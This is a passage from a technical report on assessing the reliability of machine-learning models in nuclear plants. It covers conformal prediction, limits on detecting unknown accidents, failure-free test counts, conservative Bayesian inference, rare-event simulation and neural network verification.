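Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a plant, because conditions change after calibration. Aseeri recommends recalibrating regularly on known runs that represent the plant, but a plant has few or no real accidents to calibrate on. A bound calibrated on simulated accidents applies to further runs of the same simulator, but it applies to a real accident only if the simulation is close enough.

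Weighted conformal prediction can correct for some changes by giving each calibration score the weight w = p_use / p_train, the same ratio that corrects an error rate for new conditions. Because the new case might have the highest score, the method can set a finite threshold only if that case's share of the total weight is no more than α.

In the earlier diesel example, once fast starts make up half of all runs, each recorded fast start has a weight of 50, and the weights of all 1,000 records add up to 1,000. A new fast start also has a weight of 50, or 4.8% of the new total of 1,050. With a limit of 1%, the threshold for fast starts would be infinite because 4.8% exceeds the limit. Like the reweighting of error rates, the method fails for conditions absent from the records. It also assumes that engineers know the weights and that the relation between readings and outcomes has not changed.

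Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the order or source of the cases. Instead, it adjusts the working limit after each one:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the detector wrongly rejected case t and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Each false rejection makes the next one less likely. Adding up the adjustments over T cases gives

average false-rejection rate = α + (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜₒₜ) / (ηT),

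where αₜ₌ₜₒₜ is the working limit after the last case. The working limit stays roughly between 0 and 1, so the average settles towards α as T grows. With η = 0.01, it is within about one percentage point after 10,000 cases.

A method that needs 10,000 forecasts to tune its rejection threshold can collect them in 28 hours if engineers can check a thermal-hydraulic forecast every ten seconds, but it is useless for accidents that occur once in 1,000 years. The method also needs a record of which rejections were wrong. If the software is set to treat the plant as healthy until someone proves otherwise, it counts every alarm from a slowly developing fault as a mistake and raises the threshold until the alarms stop.

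### Limits on detecting the unknown

Some unknown accidents are undetectable because their readings overlap with those of known ones. Let A be the set of readings that a detector accepts. Its two error rates add up to

false rejections + missed unknowns = 1 − [P_known(A) − P_unknown(A)].

The bracket cannot exceed the greatest difference between the two probabilities for any set of readings, called the total variation distance. If that distance is 0.6, the two error rates must add up to at least 40%, so a detector that rejects 5% of known accidents must miss at least 35% of unknown ones. More training data cannot lower this limit, but more informative readings can. Aseeri suggests adding radiation measurements, mass and energy balance checks, and longer time windows for slow accidents.

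Even when the accidents do not overlap, developers cannot tell from the training data where an unknown accident's readings will lie, because they have no examples of it. Two plants could have identical records of known accidents, yet the next unknown accident could produce readings inside A at the first plant and outside A at the second. The same training method would build the same detector for both plants, and that detector would miss the accident at the first and catch it at the second. No method can guarantee detection of all unknown accidents unless it rejects everything or makes some assumption about those accidents.

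Engineers can supply such an assumption from physics or from a list of plausible accidents, and withholding accident families tests how well it holds. In that test, the number of separate families matters more than the number of runs. SCOPE detected four of the five main families at a rate of about 100%. If those five were a random sample of all possible accidents, a 95% confidence interval for the share of families it could detect would run from 28% to more than 99%. The simulator's developers chose the accidents, so the test establishes even less than that interval suggests.

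### Uncertainty in accident surrogates

A surrogate model outputs numbers, so engineers need to know how large its error might be. The error can come from noise in the data, gaps in their coverage, the form of the model and the randomness of training. Conformal prediction accounts for all of these together by measuring the model's errors on a set of calibration runs. With 199 calibration runs and α = 0.05, developers take the 190th smallest error. If that error is 30 °C, the true temperature for a new run lies within 30 °C of the prediction with a probability of at least 95%, if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. In this basic form, the margin stays at 30 °C for every run, including one far outside the training data.

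Other methods are designed to give wider error margins for unfamiliar inputs. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) compares four of them on equipment for a particle accelerator. Outside the training conditions, all four models' prediction errors rose nearly tenfold. The typical error was about 41 for the best model, which preserves the distances between inputs, and 146 for a Bayesian neural network, which represents its parameters as probability distributions. Engineers can use an uncertainty estimate as a warning of such errors, but it does not make the prediction more accurate.

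*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen for a surrogate of MAAP, a program that simulates severe accidents. The surrogate forecasts ten pressures, temperatures and water levels over the 72 hours after a Korean reactor loses the water that cools its pumps and other equipment. It uses its own forecasts as inputs for later steps, so errors can accumulate. On average across four trained copies, 3.8% of forecasts did worse overall than always predicting each quantity's average.

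The screen calculates the average Mahalanobis distance between the forecast states and the training data. It accepted about 37% of 550 test scenarios and sent the rest to MAAP. None of the accepted forecasts was worse than the constant, for any of the four copies. But on average, 8.8% of them failed at least one engineering criterion for core-exit temperature. They missed the peak by more than 100 °C, for example, or were off by more than an hour on when the temperature passed about 1,200 °C.

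The distance was much better at finding poor overall forecasts than at finding these dangerous ones. For one trained copy, the distance had an AUROC of 0.895 for poor overall forecasts and 0.579 for dangerous ones, where 0.5 is chance. A forecast can be close to the training data at every step and still give the wrong peak temperature. Conversely, the forecast with the worst overall score missed the peak by only 39 °C.

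The zero may also not hold in other settings, because Jeong and colleagues chose the acceptance level after comparing alternatives on the same scenarios, and every scenario involved the same type of accident at the same type of reactor. The surrogate also received the times when safety equipment started and stopped, some of which came from the full MAAP simulation it would replace. Jeong and colleagues recommend the surrogate for offline screening of accident scenarios and say that the distance is neither a calibrated out-of-distribution detector nor a safety gate.

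## How much testing would establish a failure probability?

No detector rejects every unfamiliar input, so engineers also need to know how often the model itself fails. They can give it many test demands and count its errors, but a safety function should fail so rarely that a realistic series of tests contains no failures. Engineers therefore need to work out how much a run of successes proves.

### Counting tests without a failure

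If a model fails on each demand with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below p, engineers need enough tests that a model with failure probability p would pass them all only 1% of the time. For confidence 1 − δ, they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to δ, which gives

n = ln δ / ln(1 − p).

| Claimed failure probability | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
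|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. The 99% confidence level means that a model with a failure probability above the bound would pass all n tests at most about 1% of the time, not that this particular model has a 99% chance of being below the bound.

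A model has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 demands meets a claim of 1 in 1,000, but it would get through 4,603 tests without a failure only 10% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 44,000 demands.

The British nuclear station Sizewell B has a computer-based reactor protection system. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on it to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand. By the formula, 5,000 passes give 99.3% confidence in that claim but only 39% confidence in 1 in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes 1 in 10,000 as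 a target in the assessment of the same system.

Real accidents are too rare to supply this many tests. If small pipe breaks happen once in 1,000 reactor-years, 4,603 of them would take 4.6 million reactor-years. Simulation is far quicker, since the desktop computer that produced the public accident benchmark needed about 1.1 hours per run. It could complete 46,050 runs in just under six years, and 100 such computers could do so in three weeks. Running enough tests is therefore feasible for many nuclear safety functions, but making them realistic is harder.

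### What counts as one test

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets conditions for this kind of calculation. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the tests must follow the same distribution as real demands and be independent of one another. There must be more than 100 tests, none of which produces a failure, and engineers must have an adequate way of detecting failures. A reactor protection system meets some of these conditions easily. Operators reset it after each trip, so every test can start from the same state. Every simulated accident should cause a trip, so a failure to trip is obvious.

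A model that diagnoses faults or reads inspection images is harder to judge. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* describes the ideal judge as one that reports a failure if and only if there is one. If a judge misses a random half of a model's errors, engineers need twice as many tests to support the same claim. More tests would not help if the judge shares the model's mistakes, as can happen when one simulator supplies both the training data and the answers treated as correct.

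Independence also depends on what engineers count as a demand. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, suggest that a demand on a self-driving vehicle could be a whole trip. For a plant monitor, the equivalent is a whole fault or transient, not a single reading. The Purdue reactor data contain 418,080 abnormal readings from eight staged events. If a model classified them all correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would be about 7 in a million if each reading counted as a test, but 31% if each event did. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* offers a way to check how far a claim depends on assuming independence.

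### When the tests follow the wrong profile

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, but only 100 of them involve large pipe breaks. If real demands have the same mix, the 95% upper bound on its overall failure probability is 3 in 10,000. For large breaks alone, the bound is about 3%, because it rests on only 100 tests. If large breaks are 20% of real demands, they could contribute 0.2 × 0.03, or 6 in 1,000, to the overall failure probability, which is about 20 times the original bound.

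Bishop and Povyakalo derive a general bound for such mismatches. Let sᵢ be the share of real demands that are of kind i, nᵢ the number of tests of that kind, and qᵢ the model's unknown failure probability on it. The chance of passing every test is at most exp(−Σ nᵢqᵢ). If this chance is to be at least δ, then Σ nᵢqᵢ cannot exceed ln(1/δ), which is about 3 at 95% confidence. The failure probability in use is Σ sᵢqᵢ. It is highest when all the failures fall on the kind of demand with the largest real share per test, so

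failure probability ≤ max(sᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1/δ).

The paper's worked example divides 3,000 tests among five kinds of demand. One kind gets six tests because engineers expect it to make up 0.2% of demands. If they are right, the 95% bound on the failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. If its real share is 10.2%, the formula gives a bound of 5.1%, which is 51 times as high, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%, or 40 times as high.

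Protecting the bound against an error in the profile takes fairly few extra tests. With 300 more tests of the neglected kind, a ten-point error raises the bound by a factor of at most 2.3. The bound can still rise because the error could affect another thinly tested kind. With 300 more tests of every kind, which adds 50% to the total, the original bound holds whichever kind the error affects. Engineers who know nothing about the profile would need about 4,600 tests of each kind to claim a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, or about 78,000 tests for the 17 accident types in the public benchmark.

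The tests for each kind of demand must still resemble real demands of that kind. A hundred tests of large breaks at full power are no evidence about large breaks at half power. Bishop and Povyakalo also apply their formula to parts of a program, using the number of times the tests run each part. This is little use for a typical neural network, which runs the same code for every input, with only the numbers changing.

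*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI systems. The method models how often each operating condition occurs, uses that model to decide when testing can stop, and reweights existing tests whose mix of conditions differs from the model's. It estimates the failure probability from the observed failure rate p̂, with a margin proportional to √(p̂/n). This margin is a large-sample approximation and is unreliable when a test produces no failures, because p̂ and the margin are then both zero, which wrongly implies that the system cannot fail. Engineers should use the failure-free formula in that case.

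### Targets that testing cannot reach

Aviation's reliability targets are stricter than those of most nuclear protection systems, and its engineers found early that testing had limits. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

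Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which update a starting belief as evidence arrives. If observers with no opinion about a program see it run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, assessors can give even odds that the system will run another 1,000 hours without one. They could give even odds on a million failure-free hours only if they had been almost that confident before the test.

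The difficulty remains even when testers fix the errors they find. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

These limits affect nuclear plants mainly when a model acts continuously. It is feasible to test in simulation whether a protection system meets a target of one failure per 10,000 demands. A controller allowed one dangerous event per 10,000 years would need about 46,000 years of failure-free operation to demonstrate that rate with 99% confidence, which only a large simulation running much faster than real time could provide.

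### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods can include that knowledge. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible failure probabilities. Assessors can rarely justify that much detail, and their choice of prior can affect the result. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only partial prior knowledge. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), assessors give a lower limit on the failure probability, which can be zero, and their confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than a goal ε. The method then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits those two statements.

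If the claim is a failure probability of at most b, and the goal ε is stricter than b, the worst prior is easy to find. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, the worst value that meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where a system that violates the claim is most likely to pass the tests anyway. After n tests without failure, confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

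The table shows how many tests this formula requires for 99% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, if the goal is 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75,500 |
| 50% | 51,100 |
| 90% | 26,600 |
| 95% | 18,300 |
| 99% | 0 |

With 50% prior confidence, the method needs more tests than the 46,050 required by the classical formula, but it also gives a probability that the claim is true, which the classical formula does not. A prior confidence of 90% saves a lot of testing, but only because the goal is ten times as strict as the claim. If the goal were 1 in 20,000, the same prior confidence would still require about 48,000 tests.

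The main objection is that nobody may be entitled to 90% confidence before testing. Engineers might justify it by citing a good development process, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that n successes in n earlier projects support an expected success rate of only (n + 1)/(n + 2) for the next. Eight successes would justify 90%, but each of those eight systems would first have to be shown to meet the same strict goal. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that excludes methods for predicting reliability from development data, on the grounds that their results did not deserve confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference at least makes the starting belief explicit, so a regulator can challenge it.

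A confidence bound also cannot go straight into a plant's risk model. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) studied this problem for a subsystem whose failure probability an expert can state with only partial confidence. Being 99% sure that a subsystem fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands leaves a 1% chance that it fails more often. If it could fail every time in that case, the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1%. Failure-free tests make that extreme case very unlikely. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep working after such tests, which are closer to what a risk model needs.

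### Applying the method to learned components

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a classifier. It gives bounds on the sum of the probability of a missed detection and the probability of a false alarm per classification. It also covers cases in which assessors know that errors occurred but are unsure of their type.

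When faults are rare, a monitor that never raises an alarm can satisfy a bound on this sum, so the bound can be as misleading as average accuracy. A plant needs a separate bound on the miss rate among faulty readings, and only tests with faults count towards it.

Another approach divides the possible inputs into small cells. Engineers use the operating profile to estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. To measure robustness, they make many small changes to an input in the cell and record how often the model's answer becomes wrong. Multiplying each cell's frequency by its error rate and adding the results gives an overall failure probability. This approach can require too many cells. The Hope Creek pump data have 69 signals, and splitting each signal into "high" and "low" gives 2⁶⁹ cells, or about 600 billion billion. Most would contain no data, so the result would depend on assumptions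 about them. Engineers must also know the right answer for each cell, because a model can give the same wrong answer throughout a cell.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) have not endorsed a figure of this kind. Their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), sorts AI uses by autonomy and by the significance of a failure, but makes no claim about how to quantify the risk. The regulators expect that techniques for verifying AI in high-consequence uses may eventually be developed. The test-count formula can already produce a failure probability for a fixed model, but it is difficult to justify the operating profile and the means of judging correctness well enough for a regulator to accept that number.

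### A reactor controller with no severe failures

A reactor-control experiment from December 2025 shows how much uncertainty can remain after a perfect test result. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to change a simulated reactor's power. Given the starting and target power, the model writes six numbers that set the position, start time and speed of two banks of control rods. The team trained versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated scenarios and tested each in 2,000 new runs. They counted a run as a severe failure if the final power missed the target by more than 10%.

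| Training scenarios | Within 5% of target | Severe failures in 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 0 |

Only the 2,000 test runs count toward the bound, because training examples are not tests. Two thousand runs without a severe failure give an upper bound of 0.15%, or about 1 in 670, at 95% confidence, and 0.23%, or about 1 in 430, at 99%. Using the 100,000 training scenarios by mistake would make the 95% bound 50 times too low. Since the team could simulate that many scenarios for training, it could probably also have run the 46,050 tests needed to support a bound of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence.

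The result also depends on what counts as a severe failure. In 53 runs, the model missed the target by more than 5%, and the 99th percentile of its error was 7.22%. These figures contradict a statement elsewhere in the paper that the worst error was under 2%. The model met the 5% limit in every medium and large power change but in only 86% of small ones. The success rate would therefore be below 97.4% at a plant that mostly makes small adjustments.

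Lee and colleagues limit their claim to reliability "under the sampled distribution", meaning the range of conditions from which they drew their scenarios. Every run started at the same power, with the rods in the same positions and the cooling system in its normal state. The tests included no faulty sensors, worn rod drives or abnormal plant conditions. The model gave one command per run and could not correct it as the power changed. The score used only the final power, so a run with a dangerous peak on the way could count as a success. The 0.15% bound covers none of these risks, and Lee and colleagues say their results do not establish safety for deployment.

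The researchers also tested one wider range of conditions by training another version of the model on two sets of starting rod positions, which it received as extra inputs. With the rods in the new arrangement, this version missed the target by more than 10% in 1.8% of 2,000 runs, and its worst error was 21.2%. That failure rate is 12 times the bound from the original test. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions are different models, but a plant that used the original bound for both arrangements would have had no evidence that it held for the second.

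### Does retraining reset the evidence?

The retrained controller also behaved differently under the original starting conditions. The share of runs within 5% of the target rose from 97.4% to 99.6%, which would look like an improvement on its own, but the share within 1% fell from 92.0% to 67.3%. The largest error was 10.5%, so the retrained controller had at least one severe failure, while the earlier version had none.

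Bishop and Povyakalo note that when conventional software fails, engineers have to correct it and retest it from scratch. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is because a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much worse that fault could make the program. Programmers can sometimes show that a repair affects only one part of the code, but developers of a machine-learning model usually cannot, because retraining can change every parameter.

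Some evidence from an earlier version can carry over if engineers have good reason to think the new version is no worse. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* derives bounds for a system B when B and an earlier system A have both run without failure and there is evidence that B is at least as reliable as A. Higher average accuracy is only weak evidence that B is at least as reliable, as the reactor controller shows.

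Engineers can also compare the old and new models directly. The new model can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability + probability of disagreement.

Engineers can compare a retrained model with the previous version on ordinary plant records, even if nobody knows the right answers. If the two versions agree on all of 46,050 independent inputs from the operating profile, engineers can be 99% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1 in 10,000 such inputs. But retraining is usually meant to change some answers, so people would have to judge the cases in which the versions differ. Engineers would still need to include simulated accidents in the comparison.

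An old set of simulated tests is easy to rerun, but passing it is weaker evidence if developers keep retraining until a version passes. Suppose they try ten versions, each of which fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. Each has a 1% chance of passing all 4,603 tests, so if the versions fail on different inputs, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10%. Training on the failed tests makes the problem worse, because the model can learn those cases without improving on others. To support a new claim with 99% confidence, the final version needs fresh tests that played no part in its training or selection. A plant that retrained a model every month and claimed a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 from testing alone would need 46,050 new tests a month.

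## How can engineers find failures that ordinary testing would miss?

A good model will pass nearly all simulated tests drawn at random. Engineers can use these passes to put an upper limit on its failure probability, but not to learn where it fails. They can look for those failures by steering the simulation towards them or by analysing the model mathematically.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks for simulation: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure. A method that does one well may not help much with the others.

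### The cost of random simulation

Suppose that a learned controller regulates the cooling of a simulated reactor and fails in a share p of runs. After n random runs, the share of failures is an estimate of p, with a relative error of

√((1 − p) / (np)).

If the failure probability p is 1 in 100,000, engineers need about 10 million runs to estimate it to within 10%. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number. The desktop computer that produced the public accident benchmark took 1.1 hours per run. At that speed, 100 computers would need more than 12 years to finish.

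### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then corrects for this. Engineers choose a proposal, a distribution in which dangerous conditions are common, and calculate

p̂ = (1/n) Σ Iᵢ w(xᵢ),

where Iᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The weight w(x) is how common condition x is in the operating profile divided by how common it is in the proposal.

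In an invented case, only the cooling water's temperature varies, following a bell curve with an average of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. The controller fails above 32.8 °C, which happens about once in 100,000 runs. If engineers centre the proposal on 32.8 °C and keep the same spread, half of their runs fail. A run at exactly 32.8 °C gets a weight of about 1/9,000, because that temperature is about 9,000 times as common in the proposal as in reality. About 480 runs then give the same 10% precision that took 10 million random runs.

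Now suppose that the controller also fails when the water is below 7.2 °C. The true failure probability is 2 in 100,000, but the chance that a run from this proposal has such cold water is less than 1 in 100 million billion. Engineers would get an estimate near 1 in 100,000, half the true value, and the calculated error would still be about 10%, so nothing in their results would reveal the mistake. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) lists unbiasedness as an advantage of importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased even here, but its average would approach the true value only over far more repetitions than anyone could run.

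As a precaution, engineers often draw some of the runs from the ordinary operating profile. If a tenth of the runs come from there, no weight can exceed 10, so a single surprising failure cannot dominate the estimate. But 48 ordinary runs have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including a cold-water failure.

The ideal proposal would contain only failures, in their real proportions, but engineers would need to know all the failures to build it. Adaptive methods approximate it in rounds, using the failures and near-failures from one round to improve the next. Long transients make this harder because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for each time step. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses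 a proposal that depends on the system's state at each step, and reports more accurate estimates than random simulation and earlier importance sampling on four systems.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into a series of more common events. Suppose the controller fails if the fuel exceeds 1,200 °C. The probability of reaching that temperature is the probability of reaching 800 °C, times the probability of reaching 900 °C in runs that have reached 800 °C, and so on up to 1,200 °C.

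| Peak fuel temperature | Share of runs from the previous level | Probability in a random run |
|---|---|---|
| 800 °C | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 900 °C | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 °C | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,100 °C | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,200 °C | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers start with 1,000 random runs. The hottest 100 exceed 800 °C, so 800 °C becomes the first threshold. The software then slightly changes the conditions of each of these 100 runs and simulates them again. It keeps a changed run only if it also exceeds 800 °C, and otherwise counts the old run again. It also accepts changes toward rarer conditions less often, so that common conditions stay more frequent than rare ones. After 900 such steps there are 1,000 runs above 800 °C, and the hottest tenth set the next threshold. Five levels take 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 runs.

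If the runs within each level were independent, the relative error would be √(5 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)), or about 21%. Random simulation would need 2.2 million runs for the same precision. In practice, subset simulation's error is larger because each changed run resembles the run it came from. Its advantage over random simulation grows as failures get rarer. According to *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), the relative error depends on ln(1/p) for subset simulation and on √(1/p) for random simulation, where p is the probability of failure. When p falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, √(1/p) grows about 32-fold and ln(1/p) doubles.

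The 10% share at each level is a compromise. According to *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026), a much smaller share would make each level a rare-event problem itself, while a much larger one would require too many levels. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) applies the method to power grids that lose stability after a disturbance, and reports a more accurate estimate than random simulation gives with the same number of runs.

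Subset simulation requires a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as peak temperature. A diagnosis is either right or wrong, so engineers can instead measure the gap between the classifier's score for the right label and its highest score for a wrong one. This helps only if the gap narrows gradually as conditions approach a failure.

The method can also discard runs that later levels would need to find a failure. If a partly blocked channel stays cool until its flow suddenly stops, runs with a partial blockage would not be among the hottest 100 at the first level, so later levels might never include a full blockage. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling to deal with several separate failure regions.

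### Results from passive cooling systems

Nuclear analysts use these methods on passive safety systems, which cool a reactor by gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. Such a system can fail with every component intact if the flow is too weak. Analysts therefore simulate many combinations of temperature, pressure and heat transfer, often replacing the slow simulation with a surrogate model.

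*Reliability analysis of passive residual heat removal system* (2025) uses a neural network as the surrogate for a system that removes heat from a reactor after shutdown. The study found a failure probability of zero over 72 hours under normal uncertainty, and 0.035% under extreme conditions such as the late opening of a steam generator's safety valve. Zero means only that no sampled case failed. With 10,000 random cases, for example, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.03%, nearly as high as the estimate for extreme conditions. That bound would also apply only to the surrogate, which could mispredict how the real system behaves.

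Errors in a surrogate do less harm if it only chooses which cases to simulate. *Reliability Assessment of Passive Safety Systems for Nuclear Energy Applications* describes a method in which subset simulation with a neural network builds the proposal distribution, and importance sampling then uses it to estimate the failure probability. The network becomes more accurate near the failure boundary as more simulations are run. If analysts run the full simulation on the final samples, an error in the network can make the proposal less efficient or leave out a failure region, but it cannot turn a simulated failure into a success. *Reliability assessment of equal height difference passive containment cooling system* (2025) applies a similar method to a system that cools the containment building, and reports that it reduces computation most when failures are least likely.

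In *An Approach to Assessment of Reliability of Passive Safety Systems*, Kumar (2026) demonstrates an assessment on the isolation condenser of the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor. She warns in her slides that full simulations of large volumes with natural convection, wide uncertainty ranges and long transients can become numerically unstable. If analysts discard a run because it crashed under extreme conditions, they may be discarding one of the failures they are looking for.

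### When a surrogate misses a way to fail

*Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) measured what happens when a surrogate misses one of several ways a system can fail. A Kriging surrogate gives an uncertainty with each prediction. In active learning, the software runs the slow calculation that the surrogate approximates at the point where the prediction of whether the system fails is least certain, then updates the surrogate and repeats. In these tests, it stopped when the estimated error of the failure probability was at most 2% in two consecutive rounds, or when it reached its limit on calculations.

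In 198 runs, the surrogate did not learn at least one failure mode, meaning its estimate for that mode was not within a factor of two of the true probability. All 198 runs underestimated the total failure probability. In 181 of them, the budget ran out, so the user could tell that something was wrong. The stopping rule accepted the other 17, although their estimates were between 38% and 89% of the true value.

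On three systems with several failure modes, a gradient-based search from several starting points missed a mode in 59 of 60 runs. Choosing from a fixed pool of random candidates missed modes less often, and Yeh recommends it as the default, along with a check that the calculations cover all the failure modes. The check matters because pool selection produced 13 of the 17 accepted underestimates.

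Yeh's test cases were mathematical functions and two steel frameworks, so the rates may be quite different for a reactor. He also did not plan the analysis of underestimates in advance and classes it as exploratory. But the same mechanism halved the estimate in the cold-water example, and it makes a plant look safer than it is.

Engineers can try to make a surrogate's estimate cautious instead. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews methods for doing so. One simple approach treats every case within a margin ε of the limit as a failure, which gives

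failure probability ≤ P(surrogate within ε of the limit or beyond it) + P(surrogate error above ε).

The last term causes the difficulty. If a conformal margin holds 95% of the time, that term can be as large as 5%, which is 5,000 times a failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to reach a failure. In Lee (2018), *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the search uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. At each time step the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as noise on a sensor or a change in water temperature, and the simulator calculates what happens next. The algorithm earns a reward for reaching a failure and pays a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes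 the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where s is the state of the simulation, a is the disturbance and E is the set of failures.

Lee used this method to look for the most likely near-collisions in tests of a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A variant finds failures that occur in one system but not in another. Engineers could use it to look for situations that a plant model handled before retraining but no longer handles, including situations missing from plant records.

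The probability of failure is the total across all the paths that lead to it, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path. Suppose one path through a sensor fault has a probability of 1 in a billion, while slow clogging can cause a failure along a million different paths, each with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The search should return the sensor fault, even though clogging is the far greater danger, with a total probability of 1 in 10,000.

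The search can also return unhelpful failures. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it tended to produce crashes that no vehicle could have avoided and to repeat the same types of crash. They added knowledge about driving to the reward, and the search then found a wider range of failures. In a plant, the equivalent of an unavoidable crash would be a pipe break too large for any controller to handle. If a search finds nothing, the controller may be safe, or the algorithm may have searched in the wrong places.

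### Proving that a network stays within limits

A simulation covers one set of conditions at a time, whereas formal verification of a neural network covers every input in a region at once. The simplest method, interval bounds, starts with the range of each input and works through the network, calculating the lowest and highest value that each unit could have. Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A very small network might calculate

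y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

for inputs a and b between 0 and 1. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so the first term lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second term, so the interval bound for y is 2. The true maximum is only 1, because a − b and b − a cannot both be positive. The interval calculation misses this because it treats the two terms as unrelated. If the safety limit for y were 1.5, the network would be safe but interval bounds could not prove it.

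Linear bounds keep track of how each term depends on the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel and the bound is exact. Another way to get an exact bound is to split the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the second term is zero and y equals a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the first term is zero and y equals b − a, which is also at most 1.

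Larger networks usually need both techniques. Branch and bound calculates linear bounds for the whole region and splits the region wherever the bounds are too loose. The number of cases can double with each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative, so 50 such units could produce more than a million billion cases. Good solvers avoid checking most of them individually by proving large groups safe together.

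### What the latest solvers can handle

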